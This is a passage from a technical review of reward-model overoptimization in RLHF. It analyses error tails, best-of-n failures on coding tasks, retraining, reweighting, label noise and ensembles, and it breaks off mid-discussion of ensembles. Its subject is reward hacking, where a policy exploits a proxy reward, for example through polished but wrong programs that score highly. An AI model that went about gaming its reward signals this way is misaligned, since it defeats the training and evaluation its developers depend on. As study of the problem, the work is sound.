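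Sampling also misses rare errors. If a reward model wildly overrates one response in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 has only about a 15% chance of containing one. Kwa and colleagues therefore searched for high-scoring sequences as well, using the reward model's gradient to choose which tokens to swap at each step. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary text, but Llama would generate it with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$.

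A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of about 13.4 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward. By the usual formula, choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary responses gives the same KL divergence. To gain one point of average reward per nat at that frequency, the sequence would have to score more than 1,300 points above average. The search therefore found no sequence that a policy could use for catastrophic Goodhart, although it covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts.

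Best-of-n chooses among responses to a single prompt, so the distribution within each prompt matters. Pooling responses to different prompts can also hide the shape of that distribution. *BEACON* (2025), which develops a rule for when to stop sampling, found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were approximately normal in aggregate but were skewed or had outliers for some individual prompts.

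### From light tails to dependent errors

These are measurements of scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues say that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't imply them. If the errors are independent of quality, however, the implication does hold. Choose a number $a$ such that the gold reward is above $-a$ at least half the time. A response with an error above $t + a$ then scores above $t$ at least half the time:

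$$P(U > t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(X > t + a)$$

A heavy upper tail in the error would also appear in the scores, unless large errors tend to occur on bad responses and cancel out their low quality. In that case, error and quality would be dependent.

If the scores really are light-tailed, errors that are independent of what people value can't be heavy-tailed. This strengthens the earlier inference that the decline Gao and colleagues saw is explained by dependence between the errors and what people value. Kwa and colleagues suggest trying to build reward models without this dependence.

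The light tails and the decline came from different reward models, which weakens the argument. But Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for Llama's text looked light-tailed, is also one of the reward models that did worse than random selection on MBPP+. Errors that are independent of quality can't cause that, whatever their tail, so we can conclude that Starling's errors depend on quality, at least on those programs.

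### Scores of right and wrong answers

Independence between a reward model's error and correctness is easy to check when every answer is either right or wrong. If it holds, the scores of right answers should have the same distribution as those of wrong answers, only shifted upward. Any difference in spread or shape means that the error depends on correctness.

Yano and colleagues have the largest data set for this check. They used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, mostly in mathematics and programming. They report average statistics for 18 combinations of reward model, task and policy. Right answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers in all 18, but the scores of wrong answers had a larger variance in 16. For example, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, scores from a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model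 had a variance of 1.9 for right answers and 6.3 for wrong ones.

The pattern also holds within individual problems. In the combined figures, the scores of wrong answers varied more than those of right answers in about 80% of problem instances. Some of the excess over 50% may come from problems with very few right answers, where the variance estimate is more often too low than too high. Still, a gap this large is strong evidence against independent errors.

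In 71% of problem instances, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers the larger variance. If both distributions are normal, best-of-n eventually fails in such cases. But on GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers were skewed toward low values for all six reward models, and much of the extra variance came from very low scores. Answers can be wrong in many ways, some of them obvious, so a good reward model should produce some very low scores. The larger variance is therefore weaker evidence that best-of-n will fail, since best-of-n depends only on the upper tail.

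Yano and colleagues tested how well several distributions fit reward model scores for Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal distribution passed the test of fit for 45% of the sets of right answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. A Student-t distribution, which allows heavier tails, did about the same (44% and 27%), while a skewed normal distribution did much better (65% and 43%). In these data, the main departure from normality was skew rather than heavy tails.

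Accuracy also held up better than would be expected from the variances. For the four reward models with full results, average accuracy over the whole data set kept rising from n = 32 to n = 8,192. With an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5% overall but fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where reward hacking occurred. A fall on those problems is expected because of how the subset was defined, but average accuracy can still rise while selection lowers accuracy on many problems.

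### Thirteen reward models on labelled responses

The failures on MBPP+ are part of a wider comparison in which Gui and colleagues measured the upper tail directly. They used PPE, a public data set with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), programming (MBPP+) and instruction following (IFEval). Each prompt has 32 responses of known correctness, all from one of four language models. They tested 13 reward models on each task, giving 65 combinations of model and task.

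For each combination they compared the top eighth of the scores, which is four responses out of 32, with all the responses to the same prompt. If the top four are correct less often than average, the calibration curve has turned down far enough that the highest scores are evidence against a response. This happened in six combinations, all of them on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Right program outscores wrong one | Top eighth minus average (percentage points) | Best n | Loss from best n to n = 32 (percentage points) |
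|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

The results for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are less certain than those for the other four, because they were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested. Large size evidently did not prevent this result, since Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, also showed it.

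Where the best n is 1, the first extra draw already reduced accuracy, so the entire loss is below the starting level. Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron are the cases mentioned earlier that independent noise can't explain. Eurus was the only model with a statistically supported rise and fall, and it probably ended below its starting level too. With two draws, selection matters only when one program is right and the other wrong, which happens at most half the time. Eurus then picks the right one about 54% of the time instead of 50%, so the second draw can add at most about two percentage points. Accuracy then falls 5.9 points from that peak, to roughly four points below that of a random choice.

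By the same reasoning, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron fail on typical programs as well as on those with extreme scores. The second draw does harm exactly when wrong programs usually outscore right ones, and for Starling they did so in 61% of pairs. This differs from the usual extremal pattern because the three reward models were misleading before any selection. Perhaps the programs as a whole were unlike the models' training data, or perhaps the models gave credit for features that are more common in wrong programs. In either case, optimization increased the damage from an error that already existed.

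The top-scoring wrong programs were polished. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to parse and to contain a docstring (a description of what a function does). They were 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory prose outside the code, and 13 points less likely to include examples or assertions. Comments made up about the same share of the text in both groups. This fits causal Goodhart, in which a reward model scores presentation highly, but Gui and colleagues stress that the comparison is only descriptive, because nobody changed the prose while holding the code fixed.

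The contrasts are also evidence against noise, which should make separately trained reward models overrate different programs. For all six models, extra prose was 10 to 15 points more common among the top-scoring wrong programs, which suggests a shared systematic error. The evidence is limited because all six scored the same pool, may have had similar training data, and are in the comparison only because they failed. The other seven reward models scored the same programs without a negative result in the top eighth.

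The errors also depend on which policy wrote the responses. The top eighth of Eurus's scores was 13.0 percentage points more accurate than average on programs by Llama-3-8B, but 12.7 points less accurate than average on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. For the other five reward models in the table, this difference also changed sign between policies. Errors measured on one policy's responses are therefore a poor guide to errors on another's.

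### The same answers in different formats

Gui and colleagues had Tulu-3 8B score mathematics answers with and without the question. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model and paired answers with questions from other problems. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the calibration curve had to come from the reward model's errors. The table gives the accuracy of the top-scoring 1% of answers relative to the average, in percentage points.

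| Input to the reward model | Tulu: top 1% | Tulu: best n | Skywork: top 1% | Skywork: best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +5.4 | 64 | +8.4 | 256 |
| Answer alone | −3.1 | 4 | +10.1 | 256 |
| Placeholder instead of the question | +4.9 | 96 | +8.9 | 256 |
| Question from another problem | +2.3 | 16 | +0.5 | 8 |

Only Tulu with the answer alone showed a statistically supported decline. Even with the wrong question, Tulu's highest-scoring answers were still better than average.

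The answer-only format left out the question and also presented the answer as a message from the user, whereas the other formats presented it as the assistant's reply. Reward models train on assistant replies, so the unfamiliar role is a plausible cause, alone or together with the missing question. Gui and colleagues call the role an important confound, but they didn't test the one combination that would isolate it, which is to include the question and present the answer as a user message.

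Length doesn't explain the failure, because the top-scoring answers in the failing format were shorter than the rest. They were also less likely to mark a final answer. The calibration curve turned down near the 75th percentile, so the failure began before the extreme. On GSM8K, the same change of format reduced the share of pairs in which Tulu ranked the right answer above the wrong one from 73% to 57%, but the results don't establish a decline under best-of-n.

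If unfamiliar formatting caused the error, it is the kind of out-of-distribution error involved in extremal Goodhart. But the experimenters, not an optimizer, moved the input out of distribution.

### Score shape as a warning sign

Correctness labels are expensive or unavailable for many tasks, so a warning based on scores alone would be useful. Gui and colleagues tested such a warning by splitting the prompts for each of the 65 combinations into two halves. They used one half to choose a limit on n and the other to check whether the limit improved accuracy. Nine of the 130 checks showed a clear improvement, eight of them on MBPP+.

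They then tested which measurements on the first half predicted those nine. They scored each measurement by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a case that benefited above one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The accuracy of the top eighth had an AUC of 0.98, and the share of right–wrong pairs ranked correctly had an AUC of 0.97. The spread of the upper scores, which needs no labels, did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 and a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59.

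A wide upper tail might consist mostly of right answers or mostly of wrong ones, so the plots of Kwa and colleagues address whether catastrophic Goodhart is possible but don't show whether a reward model will hold up in general. The close result for the two labelled measurements shows that, in these data, reward models with a bad upper tail were mostly poor at ranking programs in general, so ordinary accuracy would have identified them.

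Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, nevertheless use the shape of the scores to decide how aggressively to select. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap $g$ between a score and the maximum as

$$P(g \le x) = x^{1/\kappa}$$

Hsu and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ separately for each prompt by applying the Hill estimator to $1/g$. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, one response in ten billion scores within 0.1 of the maximum. If $\kappa$ is 1, a tenth of responses do, and if $\kappa$ is 5, 63% do. They call a large $\kappa$ "heavy-tailed", by which they mean that many responses score near the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term in a different sense, in which a score with a maximum can't have a heavy tail, so the two sets of measurements don't contradict each other.

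On 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with 1,024 responses each, the estimated tails ranged from light to heavy. A single label for a reward model's tail would therefore miss most of the variation. The method weights scores exponentially, which is close to best-of-n, where $\kappa$ is small, and moves toward a more cautious linear weighting where $\kappa$ is large. This is because when many responses score near the maximum, selection can add little proxy reward, so caution gives up little.

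The tests used four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH, parts of the MMLU knowledge test and AlpacaFarm. As n grew to 1,024, best-of-n and the exponential weighting tended to gain true reward and then lose it, while the linear weighting levelled off early. The adaptive method generally reached a higher true reward than the linear weighting and avoided the later loss. In some settings it only matched the better of the fixed rules: it did about as well as best-of-n with a Llama policy and reward model on MMLU, and behaved like the linear weighting with a Gemma policy and reward model on GSM8K.

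These declines also qualify the finding that failures occur only in code. The PPE pools stop at 32 responses, and Gui and colleagues stopped at 256 in their own mathematics experiments and mostly used newer reward models. Older or smaller reward models can evidently fail on mathematics at larger n.

The improvement may not be due to the tail estimates. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with rules at the two ends of its range, but not with one intermediate rule applied to every prompt, which might have worked as well without measuring anything. The tail estimates can also be noisy with fewer than 50 samples and inaccurate when the scores form several clusters.

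Using $\kappa$ to measure how dangerous best-of-n is has a more basic problem. Replacing every gap $g$ with $g^c$, for some positive $c$, changes $\kappa$ to $c\kappa$ but doesn't change which responses best-of-n selects. The same reward model can therefore look light-tailed or heavy-tailed depending on the scale used for its scores. The estimate makes more sense for the exponential and linear weightings, which also depend on that scale because they use the size of the scores.

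### Responses that only a trained policy writes

Labelled pools can show more than a curve of averages: they can separate independent errors from dependent ones and show whether a reward model fails on typical responses or only on the highest-scoring ones. But every response in these pools came from a policy that had not been optimized against the reward model, and reinforcement learning can make very rare responses common.

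Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of response once in a billion times, and the reward model greatly overrates it. A pool of 10,000 responses has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an example, and best-of-n at any practical n will almost never select one. Yet a policy that writes such responses half the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 9.7 nats from the starting policy, roughly that of best-of-40,000. Reinforcement learning can move a policy that far, and can do so in small steps if partial versions of the response also raise the score.

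A clean calibration curve is therefore good evidence about best-of-n for n up to the size of the pool, but much weaker evidence about a training run. It barely tests two of the proposed mechanisms: extremal failures in regions the starting policy rarely visits, and adversarial patterns a policy discovers through training. The change of sign between Llama's programs and Claude's shows how much error distributions can differ even between two ordinary policies. To measure the errors that matter in reinforcement learning, an experimenter has to label responses drawn from the optimized policy.

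## Interventions on the data: retraining on the policy's own responses

An experimenter can also train a new reward model on labelled responses from the optimized policy, optimize a policy against it, and see whether the gold reward still falls. With the same number of comparisons, this should help far more against out-of-distribution failure than against noise. Adding the new comparisons to the old ones also reduces learning error, so an improvement could come from having more data or from including the optimized policy's responses.

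### The prediction from the fitted curve

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, to predict what retraining would achieve. Suppose a developer divides the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model at the start of each. If the coefficients don't change, every round covers a distance of $d/k$ and adds

$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

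The sum over $k$ rounds is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward and leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged. Gao and colleagues associate $\beta$ with the extremal part and $\alpha$ with the regressional part, so they expect retraining to reduce only the extremal part.

For example, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.15$, a single round peaks at a gold reward of about 0.79, at 28 nats. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach about 1.89. If each of the four rounds ran to its own peak, the gold reward would reach four times 0.79, or about 3.2, at 448 nats.

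Gao and colleagues state that the prediction assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and distances add up across rounds. They base the second assumption on the KL divergence in a single run, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. But distances add up only if every round pushes the policy in about the same direction, and a corrected reward model might well push it in a different one. The prediction must also fail for large $k$, because $\beta d \log k$ grows without limit.

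The assumption of constant coefficients matters most for the question of mechanisms. Dividing $d$ doesn't change the total of any term proportional to $d$, so the calculation would leave the $\alpha$ term unchanged whatever it measured. Real retraining could change $\alpha$, for instance by adding comparisons that reduce noise. The claim that retraining can't help with regressional Goodhart is therefore an assumption of the calculation. An experiment can test whether comparisons from the optimized policy remove the decline.

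### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such an experiment on prompts from AlpacaFarm. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. In the first round, the starting policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a proxy was trained on the labels. The policy was then trained against this proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. In each later round, the most recent policy generated the responses for another 1,000 comparisons. Most conditions had eight random seeds.

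With the first-round reward model, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. With fourth-round reward models, the gold reward stayed positive at high KL divergence, regardless of how Wolf and colleagues combined the data from different rounds. Improvements shrank after the third round, and a small gap between proxy and gold reward remained after the fourth.

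Pooling all the comparisons worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the first reward model. This could matter a great deal, because Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, though their setup was different and the threshold may differ too. Wolf and colleagues attribute the advantage of pooling to the larger data set. To measure how much of the total improvement came from the extra data, they would have needed a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy.

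### The conditions with a constant amount of data

Two of the conditions kept the size of the training set constant. "Take last" used only the newest comparisons, and "Sample" drew equal shares from all rounds so far. In both, the policy went back to its starting point before each round, so comparing later rounds with the first isolates the effect of the reward model's training data.

In both conditions, a thousand comparisons that included optimized responses prevented the collapse, which the same number of comparisons between ordinary responses had not done. Noise of equal size everywhere can't explain that difference, so this is direct evidence that the collapse came from responses unlike those in the original training data. The evidence comes from one small policy and very small proxies, and "Take last" had only four seeds. It also concerns a region that only training can reach, since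 best-of-n would need about $e^{201}$ draws to get to 200 nats.

The result shows where the harmful errors were, but is weaker evidence of what kind they were. A reward model trained without a certain kind of response can extrapolate to it in many ways, and which one it learns depends partly on which comparisons happened to be in its training data. New comparisons of such responses would reduce this chance error, but also any systematic error and causal errors such as a preference for padding.

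"Sample" did slightly better than "Take last", although it contained fewer comparisons from the newest policy. A plausible reason is that each new policy starts from ordinary responses and gradually moves away from them, so the reward model has to be accurate throughout that change. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) similarly found that mixing comparisons from early training with comparisons between the policy's responses before and after an update produced better policies than using either kind alone. With only the before-and-after comparisons, the reward model got slightly worse, but the policy's performance fell less than this would suggest.

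Retraining also seems to delay overoptimization to higher KL divergence rather than prevent it. Wolf and colleagues compared the distributions of rescaled proxy and gold scores during training. With pooled data, the two distributions drifted apart at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first. In the last round of "Take last", they stayed close throughout. This measure can miss errors, though, because two reward models can have the same distribution of scores but give the high scores to different responses.

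### How the formula fared

None of these conditions tests the formula $\beta d \log k$, which describes a policy that continues from the previous round and assumes that the coefficients stay constant. The successful policies restarted each round, and they improved because their reward models were better, which corresponds to better coefficients in the formula.

Wolf and colleagues also continued training from the previous policy, which worked worst. The policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged optimization, which leaves little for later rounds to select from. Starting each round from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's starting point gave steady improvement, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

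This result does not quite refute the prediction, because Wolf and colleagues ran every round at full length. The predicted gain comes from making each round shorter, so that the policy gets a new reward model before the old one does much harm. By the same formula, $k$ rounds that each cover a distance $D$ give $kD(\alpha - \beta \log D)$, so if one round ends below its starting level, each further round adds the same loss. A proper test would stop the rounds early and compare different values of $k$ at the same total distance.

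The shrinking gains are harder to reconcile with the formula, which allows every new round to contribute as much as the first. But we should expect some slowing when policies restart from the same point, because better reward models can only bring them closer to the result of optimizing the gold reward directly.

### Reweighting the comparisons one already has

Another way to change the source of the data is to keep every comparison and change how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model with a weight on each pair of responses $a$ and $b$:

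$$w(a,b) = \frac{\pi(a)\,\pi(b)}{\pi_0(a)\,\pi_0(b)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy that wrote the responses. The method gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. In expectation, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy, so the method simulates on-policy data without new responses or labels.

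The theoretical case for the method assumes that the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. If so, even with unlimited data from the starting policy, it learns the best approximation for that policy's responses, which is generally not the best for another policy's. A straight line fitted to one part of a curve has the same problem, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's first kind of extremal Goodhart. Reweighting changes which responses the reward model has to fit.

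If reweighting raises the gold reward, noise is an unlikely explanation for the overoptimization. Reweighting uses the same labels, and unequal weights make the estimate noisier because a few comparisons largely determine it. A reward model whose only problem was noise should therefore get worse. An improvement would suggest a systematic error that depends on which responses the reward model has to score accurately.

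Ackermann and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example in which they trained a policy to choose points on a plane, using a bumpy true reward and a reward model with only four hidden units. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward improved and then worsened as the policy left the region where the reward model was accurate. With reweighting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

The language model experiments used 278,496 comparisons labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. In a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold model rated the policy's summary above the reference 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds with reweighting, averaged over three seeds. The method also beat ordinary training in the other five combinations of model and task, by 3 to 28 percentage points, with one seed each. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller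 and judge instead of the gold model, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

But the method changes more than the weights. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one, which lets the policy move further. They checked this separately with a single seed:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
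| PPO with the value function and optimizer reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the new reference for the KL penalty, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the gain came from the new reference point, without any change to the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, where the standard deviation was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method.

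The weights were also nearly equal. Exact weights vary enormously for long texts, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is $e^{100}$ times less likely to write than the starting policy then loses only about 10% of its weight. With a power of 0.03, the same pair would keep only about a twentieth of its weight. Yet the win rates for four powers from 0.001 to 0.03 showed no trend (74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%), and all beat PPO's 64.4%.

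If the strength of the weights hardly matters, something else about the retraining may explain part of the gain. A reward model retrained on the same comparisons with equal weights, but with a different random initialization or data order, would make somewhat different errors. The policy would then lose some of the flaws it had learned to exploit, which would remedy noise rather than distribution shift. Ackermann and colleagues did not report this control, which corresponds to raising the weights to the power of zero. Their theory and toy example show that distribution shift can cause overoptimization, but their language-model results are only weak evidence that it did.

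### New responses without new labels

Several methods update the reward model on the policy's latest responses, using model-generated labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both do this at every training step. The second paper's reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, which are the policy's internal activations while processing a response. For each prompt, the response the reward model scores highest becomes the preferred one, and the response it scores lowest becomes the rejected one.

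In a summarization task, updating the reward model raised the win rate from 75.3% with a fixed reward model to 81.6%. This result doesn't separate the mechanisms well, because the updated reward models also became more accurate on an ordinary test set, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%, so they improved in general and not only on the policy's new responses. They also used hidden states as an extra source of information, and replacing these with random noise removed the benefit.

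The comparison conditions suggest that new responses don't reliably help by themselves. When Huang and colleagues updated only the reward model's scoring layer, with self-made labels and no hidden states, the win rate fell to 66.9% in the summarization task, although it rose slightly in dialogue. Ackermann and colleagues tested a scheme that labels the policy's new responses by how well they agree with each other. It averaged 57.1%, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO, with large variation between seeds. If a reward model overrates a certain kind of response, labels taken from its own scores repeat the mistake, whereas the gold labels in Wolf and colleagues' experiment could correct it.

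### Methods without a separate reward model

Performance also declines under direct preference methods such as DPO, which never score the policy's own responses. Rafailov and colleagues found that with a loose KL constraint, these policies often reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates one possible cause with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison in the data prefers $a$ to $b$. DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities of $b$ and $a$, so it is at its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero and $a$ doesn't. A policy that gives $a$ and $c$ half the probability each therefore minimizes the loss, even though $c$ is the worst response and had a probability of only 0.1 under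 the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison and found that all three direct methods they tested moved probability to sequences absent from the data.

Gaps in the data alone can therefore make a policy worse, without any search for responses that a reward model overrates. This supports the out-of-distribution explanation and shows that adversarial Goodhart, even in the weak sense, isn't necessary for this kind of curve. But DPO's loss can leave the probability of an unseen response undetermined, whereas a separate reward model always gives it some score. Rafailov and colleagues say that overoptimization may have different causes in the two cases. Liu and colleagues attribute overoptimization to distribution shift and uncertainty together, because preferences are most uncertain where the data is thin.

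### Changing the labels and keeping the responses

The opposite experiment keeps the responses the same and adds noise to the labels. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the paper that introduced the data set, win rates kept rising with more samples when the simulated annotators made no random errors. Randomly flipping some labels produced overoptimization. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which the win rate declined.

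Label noise alone can turn a rising curve into one that peaks and falls. Gao and colleagues saw declines even with error-free labels, so noise isn't necessary, but it may contribute to many later results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, trained all its proxies with 25% label noise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that 15% label noise lowered the gold reward for every training algorithm it compared.

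Random errors in the labels can produce a lasting decline because they lead to systematic errors in the scores, whereas light-tailed noise that is independent of quality shouldn't. The reward model generalizes from each wrong label to similar responses, so it overrates particular kinds of response, and which kinds depends on which labels were wrong.

Average accuracy can hide this damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that moderate label noise hardly changed how often reward models ranked test pairs correctly, though it made them less confident. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that, in a simulated control task, reward models trained with labelling errors were closer to the true reward on the training distribution than those trained without, but further from it on the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced.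 Because the harm from label noise appeared out of distribution, an experiment that varies only the noise or only the source of the data can't attribute the harm to one of them.

### A factorial design

An experiment to settle the matter would have to cross three factors: the source of the responses, the number of comparisons and the rate of label noise. The responses could come from the starting policy or an already optimized one, with 1,000 or 4,000 comparisons, and with all labels correct or 25% reversed. A fresh copy of the starting policy would then train against each of the eight resulting kinds of reward model, with the same prompts and gold model.

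| Change to the training data | If equal noise everywhere is the problem | If out-of-distribution failure is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many comparisons from the starting policy | Large improvement | Little change |
| The same number, from the optimized policy | Little change | Large improvement |
| 25% of labels reversed | About as harmful as losing three-quarters of the data | Little change |

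The equivalence in the last row comes from a rough calculation. Reversing a share $p$ of the labels multiplies the average signal in each comparison by $1 - 2p$, so the same precision requires about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 4 times as many when $p$ is 25%. This approximation works best when a single comparison reveals little. If 4,000 comparisons with 25% of their labels reversed gave the same gold-reward curve as 1,000 correct ones, the label noise would only be reducing the effective amount of data.

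Interactions between the factors would be as informative as their separate effects. If label noise did much less harm when the comparisons came from the optimized policy, noise and distribution shift would be parts of one process, in which the reward model's chance errors are largest where it has the least data. Much larger data sets would help separate that process from systematic error. If the advantage of using the optimized policy's responses vanished at 100,000 comparisons, the original problem would have been learning error that ordinary data can remove. If the advantage persisted, the reward model would have to be either extrapolating badly or relying on a spurious feature, and distinguishing these would require varying the feature directly as well.

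No published experiment appears to have varied the source of the comparisons, the label noise, and the amount of data in combination. Wolf and colleagues changed the source at a fixed dataset size, but varied neither the label noise nor the amount of data from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues varied both the amount and the label noise, but both groups kept the source fixed. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* combined label noise with different amounts of data, but in non-language tasks.

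The compute needed is manageable, at least at a small scale. Wolf and colleagues needed about 35 hours on one A100 GPU for four rounds with one seed, plus about 18 hours to score with the gold model. At that rate, one round for each of the eight reward models, with eight seeds each, would take roughly 850 GPU-hours, including scoring.

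## Interventions on the reward model: averaging several models

An experimenter can also train several reward models on the unchanged data and optimize the policy against their average score. Developers use such ensembles to reduce overoptimization, but they can also help diagnose its cause. Averaging shrinks errors that differ between models and leaves errors they all share, so the improvement in gold reward indicates how much of the harmful error arises by chance in training.

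### Shared and member-specific error

Suppose that reward model $j$ gives a response the score $U_j = V + C + M_j$, where $C$ is an error common to all the models and $M_j$ is particular to one of them. If the $M_j$ are independent of each other and of $C$, and have the same variance, the error of an average of $k$ models has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M)}{k}$$

In the earlier example, the gold reward had variance 1 and the error had variance 0.25. If 0.10 of that error variance is shared by all the models and 0.15 is specific to each model, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.13. Averaging a hundred reduces it to just over 0.10, and adding more models can't reduce it below the shared 0.10. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0.4 here. Averaging $k$ models then reduces the error variance only as much as averaging $k/(1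 + (k-1)\rho)$ models with unrelated errors. This effective number is 1.9 for five models and about 2.5 for a hundred.

The shared part, $C$, can contain noise as well as systematic error. Models that differ only in their random seed are trained on the same comparisons, so if a few wrong labels cause one model to overrate some kind of response, they will probably cause the others to overrate it too. That error counts as noise under the earlier test, in which each model had its own sample of comparisons, but here the models share it, so it is part of $C$.

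Averaging can also hide a decline without removing its cause, by delaying it until many more draws have been taken. In the crossover formula for right and wrong answers, averaging $k$ models with fully independent errors divides both standard deviations by $\sqrt{k}$, which multiplies the exponent by $k$. With five models, a crossover at $e^8$ draws (about 3,000) would move to $e^{40}$ (more than $10^{17}$).

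### Disagreement where the data run out

Disagreement between the models is also useful, because growing disagreement suggests that they are extrapolating. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the same comparisons about equally well, and the random seed influences which of them training reaches. These settings must give similar scores to responses like those in the training data, but they can score other responses differently.

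Agreement among reward models is less informative than disagreement. Suppose five reward models are trained on answers with zero to three citations, and each learns to add between 0.9 and 1.1 points per citation. For an answer with three citations, their scores differ by at most 0.6 points. For an answer with forty, they differ by up to 8 points, which correctly marks the answer as unfamiliar. But even the lowest score includes at least 36 points for citations, because all five models share most of the error.

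Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested how well disagreement between ensemble members predicts error. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model on comparisons of summaries, using labels sampled from a known model so that they could calculate the error of each prediction. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. They suspected the members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model. The ensemble members in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) have even more in common. They are ten scoring layers on top of one frozen model, so they can't disagree about anything the frozen layers fail to represent.

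### Five reward models from one base

The first study to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models was by Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in the main experiments, proxies of 44 million parameters. Each ensemble had five members with the same base model and the same comparisons, but different seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways:

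- *Mean:* the average of the scores.
- *Worst-case:* the lowest score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted:* the average minus a multiple of the variance between the scores.

With correct labels, the gold reward did not decline under any of the three rules in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Its final value was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With 25% of the labels reversed, the improvement was up to about 75%, and the gold reward declined only under the mean.

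Under PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules only reduced overoptimization when there was no KL penalty, but eliminated it when a small penalty of 0.01 was added. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

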